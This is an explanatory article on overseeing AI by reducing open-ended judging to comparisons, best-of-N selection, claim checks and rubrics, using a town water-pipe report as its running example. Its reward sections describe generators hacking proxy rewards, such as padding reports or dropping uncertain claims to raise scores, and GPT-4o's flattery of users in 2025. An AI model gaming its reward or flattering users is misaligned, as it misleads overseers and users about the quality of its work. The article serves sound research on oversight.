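# Turning open-ended AI oversight into choices among answers and yes-or-no claims

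## What does it mean to turn open-ended judging into selection?

Open-ended judgment means deciding how good a free-form output is, with no fixed list of answers to choose from, as a teacher does with an essay or a client does with a lawyer's memo. People who oversee AI systems face this task whenever a model writes a report, a plan or an analysis. They often cannot do it well, so they instead decide which of two or more outputs is best, or whether each statement in one output is true. Each of these narrower tasks is a reduction, meaning a choice or a set of yes-or-no questions whose answers stand in for the open-ended judgment.

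Some AI work needs no open-ended judging, because a computer can check a proof or run a program against tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call these tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when people make systematic errors in judging them.

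As models take on broader work, more of it has parts that are hard to specify precisely. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of a data analysis. The person who assigns it leaves many choices open and never mentions some of the requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting whichever looks most surprising. An automatic check written from the assignment alone would miss a violation of that requirement.

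### A report on water pipes

Suppose a town has cast-iron water pipes from the 1950s, and an official must advise the council on whether to replace them. The official asks an AI model, which writes a 900-word report recommending that the town replace every pipe over ten years. The report gives figures for past bursts, leakage, costs and the working life of new pipes. The official can read a budget but is not an engineer, and may not notice that the report leaves out relining, in which contractors coat the inside of the old pipes. In this town, relining would cost half as much as replacement.

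To judge whether the report gives good advice, the official has to know whether the figures are right, whether they bear on the decision, what is missing, and how much each fault matters. The official's answer could take any form, from a grade to a page of objections. Here the official is the judge, meaning the person or model whose verdict counts, and the AI model that wrote the report is the generator.

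In a pairwise comparison, the generator writes a second report, perhaps one that recommends replacing only the pipes that have already burst. The official reads both and picks the better one. We can't tell from this choice whether either report is good. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human verdicts, that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown.

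In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N candidates, here eight reports, and the official keeps one. The official can make seven comparisons, each between the winner so far and the next report, or grade each report separately, which is called pointwise scoring. Either way, the result depends on coverage, the probability that at least one of the eight is acceptable. If all eight leave out relining, the report the council receives will leave it out too, however carefully the official chooses.

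Claim checking works on a single report. Someone, often another model, splits the text into short statements that can be true or false on their own, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The pipe report might yield 40 statements, such as "The town recorded 31 bursts last year." If the verifier finds 36 of them supported, the report's factual precision is 36/40, or 0.9. Omitting the option of relining doesn't lower this score, because the verifier checks only the claims the report makes. An overseer who anticipated this omission could require the report to cover relining by listing it beforehand in a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for the task.

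### Why overseers ask the narrower question

Speed is one reason to use selection, and reliability is another. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they score one on its own. In *JudgmentBench*, a dataset of lawyers' assessments of AI-written legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the modern use of comparisons to him and cite education research that finds comparing less demanding than grading. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so a non-engineer may be able to oversee an engineering report.

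However, selection saves time only on the decision itself. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that a judge must read two documents to compare them, which can increase the total time. The official would read 1,800 words before comparing two pipe reports and 7,200 before choosing among eight.

Overseers also want judges to agree with each other. Two officials may differ over the report as a whole because one cares about cost and the other about digging up the high street, but both can look up the number of bursts. According to Yang and colleagues, rubrics can produce high agreement by narrowing what raters attend to, and comparisons can do so by relying on how easy it is to see a difference. They warn that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Raters may all be responding to surface cues that have little to do with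 quality, as when two officials both prefer a report because it is longer.

A fixed set of options also lets researchers score answers against a key. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models can find inconsistencies in scientific papers, uses multiple-choice questions for this reason. The same answer always gets the same score, and nobody has to rely on another company's model as the grader. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine reasoning, uses open-ended questions instead, on the view that they test reasoning better, partly because some multiple-choice questions have more than one plausible answer. It does so even though grading open-ended answers takes time and may vary from grader to grader.

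Early experiments on oversight made the same trade. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. It adapted a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result only at the end.

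Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an existing answer key. They gave participants multiple-choice questions, some from specialist exams and some about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to deal with, and let them question a chat assistant that was often wrong. Some participants chose to narrow the task further by asking the assistant separately whether each option was true or false. The paper acknowledges that unambiguous multiple-choice questions are a "relatively unrealistic" setting, and no one has an answer key for the official's pipe report.

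### How a verdict becomes a reward

The remaining reason is training, which matters most for AI safety because it changes the generator. A verdict becomes a reward when developers turn it into a number and use that number to adjust the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. Developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses using a set of reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the reward is the only measure of quality it uses.

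The source of the number depends on the reduction. For the claims in the pipe report, it can be the 0.9. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar calculation for rubrics, which divides the total weight of the criteria a response meets by the sum of all the positive weights. A comparison gives no number for a single report, so developers usually collect many comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a judge would prefer. The reward model can then score any new report, including reports that no person has read. Best-of-N needs no training, since the official can use the winning report and discard the other seven.

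Some training methods use only the differences between scores. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the generator writes several responses to the same prompt, and the training algorithm compares each response's reward with the others. Suppose the generator writes eight pipe reports whose scores average 0.8. A report that scored 0.9 becomes more likely, and one that scored 0.7 becomes less likely. If all eight score 0.9, the generator learns nothing from them, even if one covers relining and the others do not.

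Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality of the advice. Reward hacking means raising the measured score while that quality stays the same or falls. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes it as exploiting omissions or artifacts in the measured objective. The generator can do this without any intention to cheat. For example, if longer reports win more comparisons, training makes reports longer even if the advice is no better.

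Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the problem to compression. People care about many features of an output, but a reward reduces them to one score, so very different outputs can score the same. For example, a report that weighs relining against replacement and a report that ignores that choice can both get 36 claims out of 40 accepted. Training then favors whichever way of getting a high score is easiest to find, which may not involve giving better advice. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A generator that hacks its reward gets better at earning it even on new prompts, but the reward is a faulty measure of what people care about.

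Selection can exploit a flawed measure, just as training can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats reinforcement learning and best-of-N as two ways of optimizing against the same imperfect proxy. An official who chose among eight thousand reports by score alone would quite likely pick one that suits the scoring unusually well.

OpenAI had a public case of this in April 2025. An update to its GPT-4o model added, among other changes, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are about the narrowest verdicts a person can give. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers. The clicks were informative,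 since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but an official who has already promised the council new pipes may well give a thumbs-up to a report that recommends them.

### Three tests for a reduction

Whether a reduction can replace the open-ended judgment depends on whether the narrower question is easier for the judge, whether the judge makes errors on the same cases in both, and whether rewards based on either one lead to the same behavior.

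A yes-or-no claim can still be hard to judge, and how hard depends on who is judging. The official can check the number of bursts against the town's records. But judging the claim "The existing pipes will not last another ten years" would still require solving most of the original engineering problem. Bowkis and colleagues expect that whenever people break up a hard judgment, some of the parts will also be fuzzy, and experts will disagree about them. They think breaking it up is still worthwhile as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. How far that holds for the kind of research they have in mind is, in their view, an open question.

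A lower error rate can mislead, so a separate test is needed to check which reports are misjudged. Suppose the official misjudges twenty reports in a hundred when judging them whole, but only ten when going by their claims. If those ten are among the original twenty, the claim check is a clear improvement, though it doesn't prevent the remaining mistakes. If they are ten new ones, perhaps reports full of true statements that leave out an obvious option, the official is now approving bad advice that a straightforward reading would have stopped.

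Training makes it matter more where the errors are. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers optimize a model for human approval, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Errors can also share a cause. If thirty of the forty claims rest on one survey of the pipes and the survey is wrong, all thirty verdicts may be wrong, and an official who counts them as separate confirmations will be far too confident.

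Accurate verdicts do not show that training on them will improve a generator's behavior. Zhang and colleagues separately measure how well a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of responses match reference labels from stronger models, and how well a generator performs after training on those verdicts. A pass-or-fail judge could correctly pass all eight pipe reports and so give the generator nothing to learn from. Accuracy on a fixed set also describes only the reports the generator writes now, and training changes what it writes. If rewarded for supported claims, the generator can raise its score by dropping the uncertain forecast of repair costs and adding safe facts about the town's population. The verifier would correctly accept those facts, but the official would have a less useful report.

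## Is a yes-or-no question easier than the open question behind it?

Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation a problem takes, has an exact version of this question. Solving a search problem means finding a solution, such as an exam timetable without clashes. Solving the matching decision problem means only determining whether such a timetable exists. Anyone who can find the timetable can also answer the yes-or-no question, so the decision problem is no harder than the search problem. It is less obvious whether yes-or-no answers alone are enough to build the timetable.

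### Rebuilding a solution from yes-or-no answers

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula sets conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and the solver looks for values that meet every condition at once. Take a formula with three variables:

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

In words, at least one of x and y is true; if x is true, so are y and z; and y and z are not both true. Suppose the solver cannot work out the values but can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always says correctly whether a formula has a solution. Four questions are enough:

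1. Does the formula have a solution? Yes.
2. Does it have one in which x is true? No, so x must be false.
3. With x false, does it have one in which y is true? Yes, so the solver sets y to true.
4. With x false and y true, does it have one in which z is true? No, so z must be false.

The solver now has a full solution and can check it by putting the values into the formula. Each extra variable adds one question, so a formula with 300 variables needs at most 301 questions, although there are about 10^90 ways to assign the values. Theorists describe this by saying that search reduces to decision for SAT.

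The procedure needs few questions, but each can be as hard as the original problem. Question 1 is the whole satisfiability problem, and each later question is a satisfiability problem with one fewer variable than the last. The oracle therefore does all the difficult computation. Similarly, answering the town official's yes-or-no question about how long the pipes will last still requires an engineer's full analysis.

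Even if the oracle answers instantly, asking takes time because the solver has to write a new formula for each question. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar studied solvers with barely more time than it takes to read the original formula. They concluded that the reduction probably fails under that limit, since it would otherwise give surprisingly fast methods for a huge range of other problems.

The oracle's answers also have to be correct. If it wrongly answered yes to question 2, the solver would set x to true and end up with values that don't satisfy the formula. The solver would discover the error when it put those values back into the formula, but the official could only find out by waiting to see how the pipes hold up.

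### Where yes-or-no answers fall short

For some problems a solution always exists, so asking whether there is one reveals nothing. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorization, for example, so we already know that 91 has one. More specific questions help. We can ask whether 91 has a factor from 2 to 9 (yes), from 2 to 5 (no) or from 6 to 7 (yes), and then whether 6 is a factor (no), which shows that 7 is. Similarly, an overseer learns little by asking "Is anything wrong with this report?", because almost any 900-word report has something wrong with it. "Does it leave out a cheaper option?" is a more useful question.

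Choosing a better question does not always help the solver. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) studied NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes has a short solution that a computer can check quickly. Under one assumption, they constructed a problem in NP for which search does not reduce to decision. Even with an oracle that correctly answered yes or no for every instance of that problem, a solver could not find solutions in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical method. Their result holds for every definition of a solution that fits the problem, whereas earlier results covered only particular definitions.

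The assumption is that two classes of problems, EE and NEE, are different. EE contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in doubly exponential time, or 2^(c·2^n) steps for an input of length n and some constant c. With c = 1 and n = 5, that is about four billion steps. NEE contains the problems that an idealized machine could solve in the same time if it could guess a solution and only had to check it. Nobody has proved that the classes differ. Bellare and Goldwasser's conclusion implies that P ≠ NP, so a proof would also settle P versus NP, which was still open in early December 2026. Impagliazzo and Sudan independently reached the same conclusion from a different unproved assumption.

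The result does not affect SAT or the other NP-complete problems, the hardest ones in NP, where search always reduces to decision. Bellare and Goldwasser suggested a more natural case where this reduction might fail. A number x is a square modulo N if some y² leaves the same remainder as x when divided by N. An oracle could correctly decide whether x is a square modulo N, but every proof they knew that would convince a skeptic required the ability to factor N, and nobody knew how to get that ability from the oracle. A judge that always answers correctly may therefore still be unable to prove its answers.

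### Can a model recognize a better answer than it writes?

Overseers of AI usually face a slightly different comparison, between producing an answer and judging someone else's. Many rely on the belief that judging is easier. Jan Leike gives a software example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person will miss many subtle bugs in a large program written by a model. But if another model points to a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier for the person than finding it would have been.

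Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap, but they use the name for two quantities. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own, minus the average quality of a single answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, minus the share for which the selection method picks a correct one. A large gap is therefore a sign of a good judge under the first definition and a poor one under the second.

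*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of tasks in one attempt on a test of repairing real software. With eight attempts, at least one repair was correct for 79.0% of tasks, and a selector that could not see the hidden tests chose a correct one for 76.4%. Selection therefore gained 9.4 points over a single attempt and fell 2.6 points short of perfect selection. From here on, "gap" means the gain from selection over a single attempt.

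An early experiment found almost no gain from having models choose among their own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each model write several answers to the same question. They scored a randomly chosen answer to measure generation, then showed the model all its answers, asked it to pick the best, and scored that pick. Both scores came from the same set of answers, so they differed only in whether the answer was picked at random or by the model. The experiment covered 14 models, including LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and GPT-4-turbo, and tested them on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and following instructions.

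In 54 of 56 experiments, the models' own choices were not significantly better than random ones. On average, choosing changed the score by −0.76 points in mathematics, −0.99 in trivia and +0.06 on the misconception questions. The change was −0.06 on instructions, which GPT-4 graded out of ten.

These averages make selection look slightly worse than it was. One small model, LLaMA-2 7B, fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia, and without it the trivia average would be slightly positive. The strongest models gained a little on most tasks. Some gains that were not statistically significant may also be real, such as LLaMA-2 70B's 2.2-point improvement in mathematics, which was too small for the test to separate from chance. Still, the results don't support a general rule that models judge their own answers better than they write them.

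The choice was hard partly because the wrong answers came from the same model and were plausible to it. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, choosing worked much better than generating. A model can easily reject a river as the answer to a question about a painter. An official choosing among eight pipe reports from one model faces the harder kind of choice, because the reports are likely to share mistakes.

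### What newer models can recognize

More recent measurements mostly find a positive gap, though its size depends on the material. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When shown a score instead, it accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. This comparison overstates verification's advantage, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the correct score.

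Davidson and colleagues also give a fairer comparison, in which Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. When the model checks each score separately, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, which leaves the dispute open. This is still better than asking the model for the score directly, which gives the right answer half the time.

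The gap between recognizing a fact and recalling it seems to depend on how often a model has seen the fact. In experiments with invented facts, smaller models learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it, and recall caught up with enough training. The larger commercial models showed a similar pattern. They often could neither recall nor recognize old lottery numbers, which few people write about, but did both well for recent share-index prices. Extra reasoning did not close the gap.

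In the smaller models, recognition also handled changed facts worse than recall did. After Davidson and colleagues trained these models on a changed version of an invented fact, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as true. A verifier with this weakness could approve both last year's burst count and the corrected figure that replaced it.

Motwani and colleagues also found a gap in story writing, which has no answer key. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single sampled story more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

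GPT-5.2's judgments are only a proxy for quality. But when Motwani and colleagues trained the 4B model on its own comparisons, adding new criteria as training went on, human readers preferred its stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time. We can't attribute the contrast with Jiang and colleagues' results to newer models alone, because the task and the method of choosing also differed.

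For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) paid experts to mark 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad mathematics problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model then marked its own steps. On most problems, the share of steps a model marked correctly was higher than the share it had got right when solving. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had got right, making the two shares equal. Many weaker verifiers in the study approved nearly every step and so missed nearly every error.

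Someone also has to decide which yes-or-no questions to ask, and models are much worse at that. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter." The models either judged whether a single word fit the rule or listed all the words that did. The researchers scored both tasks from 0 to 1, penalizing wrong inclusions and omissions. As the models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the score for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48.

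Almost all of this difference disappeared when GPT-5.1 had time to reason, because the rule was simple enough to apply word by word. Reasoning helped less reliably when models wrote tests for computer programs, where no short rule defines a correct program. Tests written without reasoning accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, often because the tests imposed unstated requirements.

A clear gap does not guarantee that a method built on it will work. For example, researchers found in 2026 that a positive gap was not enough for debate between models to help a judge.

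### Why a proof is easier to check than a strategy memo

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples where checking a solution takes less time than finding it, about as much, and more. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. A new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Wei argues that AI models are easiest to train on tasks where people agree on what counts as a good solution, can check many solutions quickly and with little error, and can rank them by quality.

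A mathematical proof written in a formal language meets nearly all of these conditions. It is valid if every step follows from earlier ones, and a computer can check each step regardless of how anyone found the proof. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) adds that a good verifier must hold up when someone trains a generator to fool it. The paper argues that verifiers that are accurate, take little compute and hold up against such training exist only for formally defined tasks, such as proofs, running programs and the rules of games.

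Checking a proof is harder when it is written in ordinary language. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts on olympiad proofs with those of human experts. The average of a model's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid proofs ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, and changing the instructions could lower it sharply. Some errors occurred because the model supplied a necessary argument that the proof had skipped, then accepted the proof.

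A strategy memo is even harder to judge. People may disagree about what the town should want, and nobody will know for years who was right. The memo's main claim, that replacing the pipes is the best option, is also a claim that every alternative is worse. One better alternative would refute it, and if a critic suggests relining, the official can ask a contractor for a price. But if nobody suggests it, the official has to think of relining before rejecting the memo, which means solving part of the problem the memo was supposed to solve.

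The size of the gap also depends on what the judge can see. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a selector more information about the surrounding code while keeping the candidate software repairs fixed, and it recovered 40% of the possible gain instead of 24%. Wei similarly points out that an answer key or a good set of tests takes work to write but makes every later check quick. A rubric could do the same for the pipe memo, if its writer knows about relining.

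## What does a comparison between two answers reveal, and what does it hide?

A comparison produces a single fact, for example, that the official preferred report A to report B. To train a reward model on such facts, developers assume that every report has a hidden score and that judges usually pick the report with the higher score. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) traces the idea to Zermelo's earlier work on chess tournament results.

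### From choices to scores

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two reports, the model says that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Two reports with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and the higher-scoring report's chance approaches 100% as the difference grows. Suppose report A scores 2.0 and report B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so A should win 1/1.22 of the time, or 82%. If a third report, C, scores −0.5, B should beat C 73% of the time and A should beat C 92%.

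Developers have to infer the scores from the judges' choices. If 82 of 100 judges pick A, the score difference that fits best is the natural logarithm of 82/18, which is about 1.5. Most pairs get far fewer verdicts, so developers train one reward model on many pairs. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. If the reward model scores A 1.5 higher than B, the penalty is 0.20 if the judge picked A and 1.70 if the judge picked B.

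*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train agents in settings that supplied no reward. A person chose between two segments of an agent's behavior, and the agent learned from a reward model fitted to those choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries written by language models, using a reward model both for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of N summaries.

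Current training still uses comparisons but often collects more information with each one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, records whether the preferred answer is slightly better, better or much better, along with a reason in a sentence or two. Some developers also train reward models on ratings of single answers, or combine the reward from comparisons with other signals, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

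### The missing zero

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. If we add the same constant c to the score of every answer to a prompt, it cancels:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Scores of −98.0 and −99.5 therefore fit the judges' choices exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5. Lambert notes this property of the model, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from it that the training objective does not directly show whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

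Suppose both pipe reports recommend relining the pipes with a coating that leaches solvent into the drinking water. Report A tells contractors to flush the pipes for a day before reconnecting homes, and report B tells them to reconnect homes at once. If 82 of 100 engineers pick A as less dangerous, the reward model learns a difference of 1.5 between the two reports' rewards. It would learn the same difference if both reports were sound and 82 engineers picked A because it was clearer. Reinforcement learning with GRPO wouldn't correct this, because GRPO compares rewards only within one prompt. If these were the only two reports, it would make report A's dangerous advice more likely.

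In practice, a reward model's scores contain some information about quality across prompts, because one network scores the answers to all of them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They did this with six reward models, three of them trained on comparisons. Human raters had given the selected answers an average of 3.20 to 3.33 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 expected from a random selection. But training on comparisons doesn't require scores to be comparable across prompts.

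### What else the winner's name leaves out

The verdict "A is better" is the same whether A is slightly better or far better. When many judges make the comparison, a larger difference should produce a more one-sided vote, but the vote also depends on how easy the difference is to see. If 95 of 100 officials reject a report that misspells the town's name, and only 55 reject one that gets the cost wrong by two million, the Bradley–Terry gap is 2.94 for the misspelling and 0.20 for the cost error. A reward model fitted to these votes would penalize the misspelling about fifteen times as heavily as the cost error.

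Some of this loss is avoidable when the judge is a language model. Such a judge assigns a probability to every possible verdict, but developers often keep only the most likely one, which turns slight preferences into ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, instead averaged all the possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. The average matched human preferences better in 92 of 120 tests.

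A comparison also hides the judge's reasons. One official may prefer report A because it considers relining, and another because it has a neat table of costs, but both choices produce the same training example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. A written reason could expose this, but the standard Bradley–Terry penalty uses only the judge's choice.

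Reasonable judges can also have different priorities. Suppose 60 officials care most about cost and all choose A, while 40 care most about keeping the high street open and all choose B. The fitted difference between the two answers' scores is ln(60/40), or 0.41. A hundred officials who shared the same priorities but found the choice close could produce the same number. In the divided group, nobody thinks A is only slightly better, and training on that score will favor the majority's priority every time.

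### When preferences go in a circle

Disagreement can also produce a set of preferences that no scores can fit. Suppose one council member ranks three reports A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each member is consistent. One person who weighs three criteria can produce the same cycle by always preferring the report that wins on two of them.

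Scores could represent this cycle only if r(A) were higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A), which is impossible. If the three majorities are equally large, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when it gives all three reports the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance in every comparison, just as it would if the council had no preferences.

Language models produce cycles when they act as judges, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all sets of three summaries formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a judge who chose at random. Because eight summaries contain 56 sets of three, 33% to 50% of the documents still had at least one cycle, depending on the judge.

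Rates of inconsistency vary with the judge and the material. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent preferences in 4–8% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and in 21–23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), newer models compared solutions on one aspect at a time, such as logical soundness, and 2–11% of sets of three were still inconsistent. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) also found that cycles persisted when a model judged each item on a checklist separately.

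Researchers disagree about what causes the cycles. Gupta and Kumar regard them as scattered noise, partly because a method for repairing them did not bring the rankings closer to human ones. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was most inconsistent when all three answers came from models of similar ability. This fits the noise explanation, since near-ties are easy to get wrong. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead proposes that a model behaves like the council, combining several rankings that are each consistent. The cause matters for training because repeating each comparison would reduce noise, but would only measure a real conflict between priorities more precisely.

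A single score can also fit preferences poorly when they contain no cycle. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Each model has one Bradley–Terry score. Those scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating its sibling yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes. Across the site, votes between two versions of a model were as one-sided as the formula would predict if the gap between their scores were 37% larger, possibly because a difference stands out more when everything else is alike. Candidates in best-of-N also come from one model, so their scores may have the same problem.

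### Letting the judge say more

The simplest fix is to let the judge declare a tie. Guan and Du include a "no preference" option because forcing a choice between two equally good or equally bad solutions adds noise. Ties mostly occur when the choice is close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for Chatbot Arena pairs whose decisive votes split almost evenly.

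The original Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so developers have to drop them, count each as half a win for both sides, or use an extended model. The choice affects the results. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, the 37% excess between versions of a model shrinks to 19% when ties count as half wins. Judges may also rarely declare ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model declared a tie in 3.9% of comparisons, although its separate scores for the same pairs were equal 59.8% of the time. A tie also doesn't show whether the answers are good enough, since two dangerous reports can tie as easily as two good ones.

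A "both are bad" option does address the missing zero. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build it into the formula by treating rejection as another candidate whose score is always 0. With two reports, the probability of choosing A becomes

P(A) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is a score measured from the point of rejection. A positive score means that judges would choose the report over rejecting it more often than not. We can apply this to the two dangerous reports and to two good ones, keeping the difference between A and B at 1.5:

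| | R(A) | R(B) | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dangerous reports | −2.0 | −3.5 | 11.6% | 2.6% | 85.8% |
| Two good reports | 3.5 | 2.0 | 79.8% | 17.8% | 2.4% |

In both rows, 82% of the judges who choose a report choose A, so the two situations would look identical without the last column. Rho and Lee use the zero point to withhold an answer when no candidate is acceptable.

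This option also has drawbacks. A judge who rejects both reports doesn't say which is worse, so the developer loses the comparison. The instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference limit that loss by reserving "neither response is valid" for egregious problems. Developers may also discard the information after collecting it. According to Rho and Lee, developers used the label only to remove examples before training for an earlier dataset in the same series.

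Voters' standard for a "bad" answer can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, but their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among individual voters followed over time. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters may have come to expect more as AI improved, or become better at noticing flaws. Either way, a "both are bad" vote from 2023 doesn't mean the same thing as one from 2024, and a reward model trained on both would learn a mixture of different standards.

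Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using other unchanged models as a reference. For each model, they estimated each month's shift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

A fixed reference answer can also set the threshold for an acceptable answer to a single prompt. An engineer could write one acceptable pipe report, and the official could compare every candidate with it. A candidate that usually beats the reference is probably acceptable. But someone has to write a good reference for each prompt, and cycles can make the candidates' ranking depend on the choice of reference. Xu and colleagues found this when they ranked models by how often each beat a fixed opponent. Comparing every model with every other gave rankings closer to those of human voters, but for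 20 models that takes 190 pairings instead of 19.

A reference of unknown quality can make selection worse. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged the scores of answers written by two other models and subtracted that average from every candidate's score. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtraction moved selections away from prompts with good candidates and toward prompts with poor ones, because an answer could now score well just by being better than weak references.

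The remaining fix is to ask separately whether each answer is acceptable. Besides comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues collected ratings of summaries from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether ratings help a reward model by training two versions on the same rated answers. One learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt, and the other also learned each prompt's average rating. The second version ranked slightly fewer pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (75.3%, compared with 76.1%). But when each version chose the best 30% of answers across all prompts, the second version's choices were rated 0.118 points higher.

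Rating the reports requires a judgment that the official could skip when comparing them. Common sense is enough to choose report A, which includes flushing the pipes, but to rate it unacceptable, the official must know that the coating is unsafe. An official who doesn't know this will approve report A and won't choose a "both are bad" option.

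## Are judges more reliable when they compare than when they score?

An official judging eight pipe reports can score each one separately or compare them two at a time. Researchers have tested both formats, mostly with AI judges, and their results seem to conflict. Comparing helps a judge tell similar answers apart, but it also makes some judges easier to sway with a confident tone.

### Why a judge's scores can look better than they are

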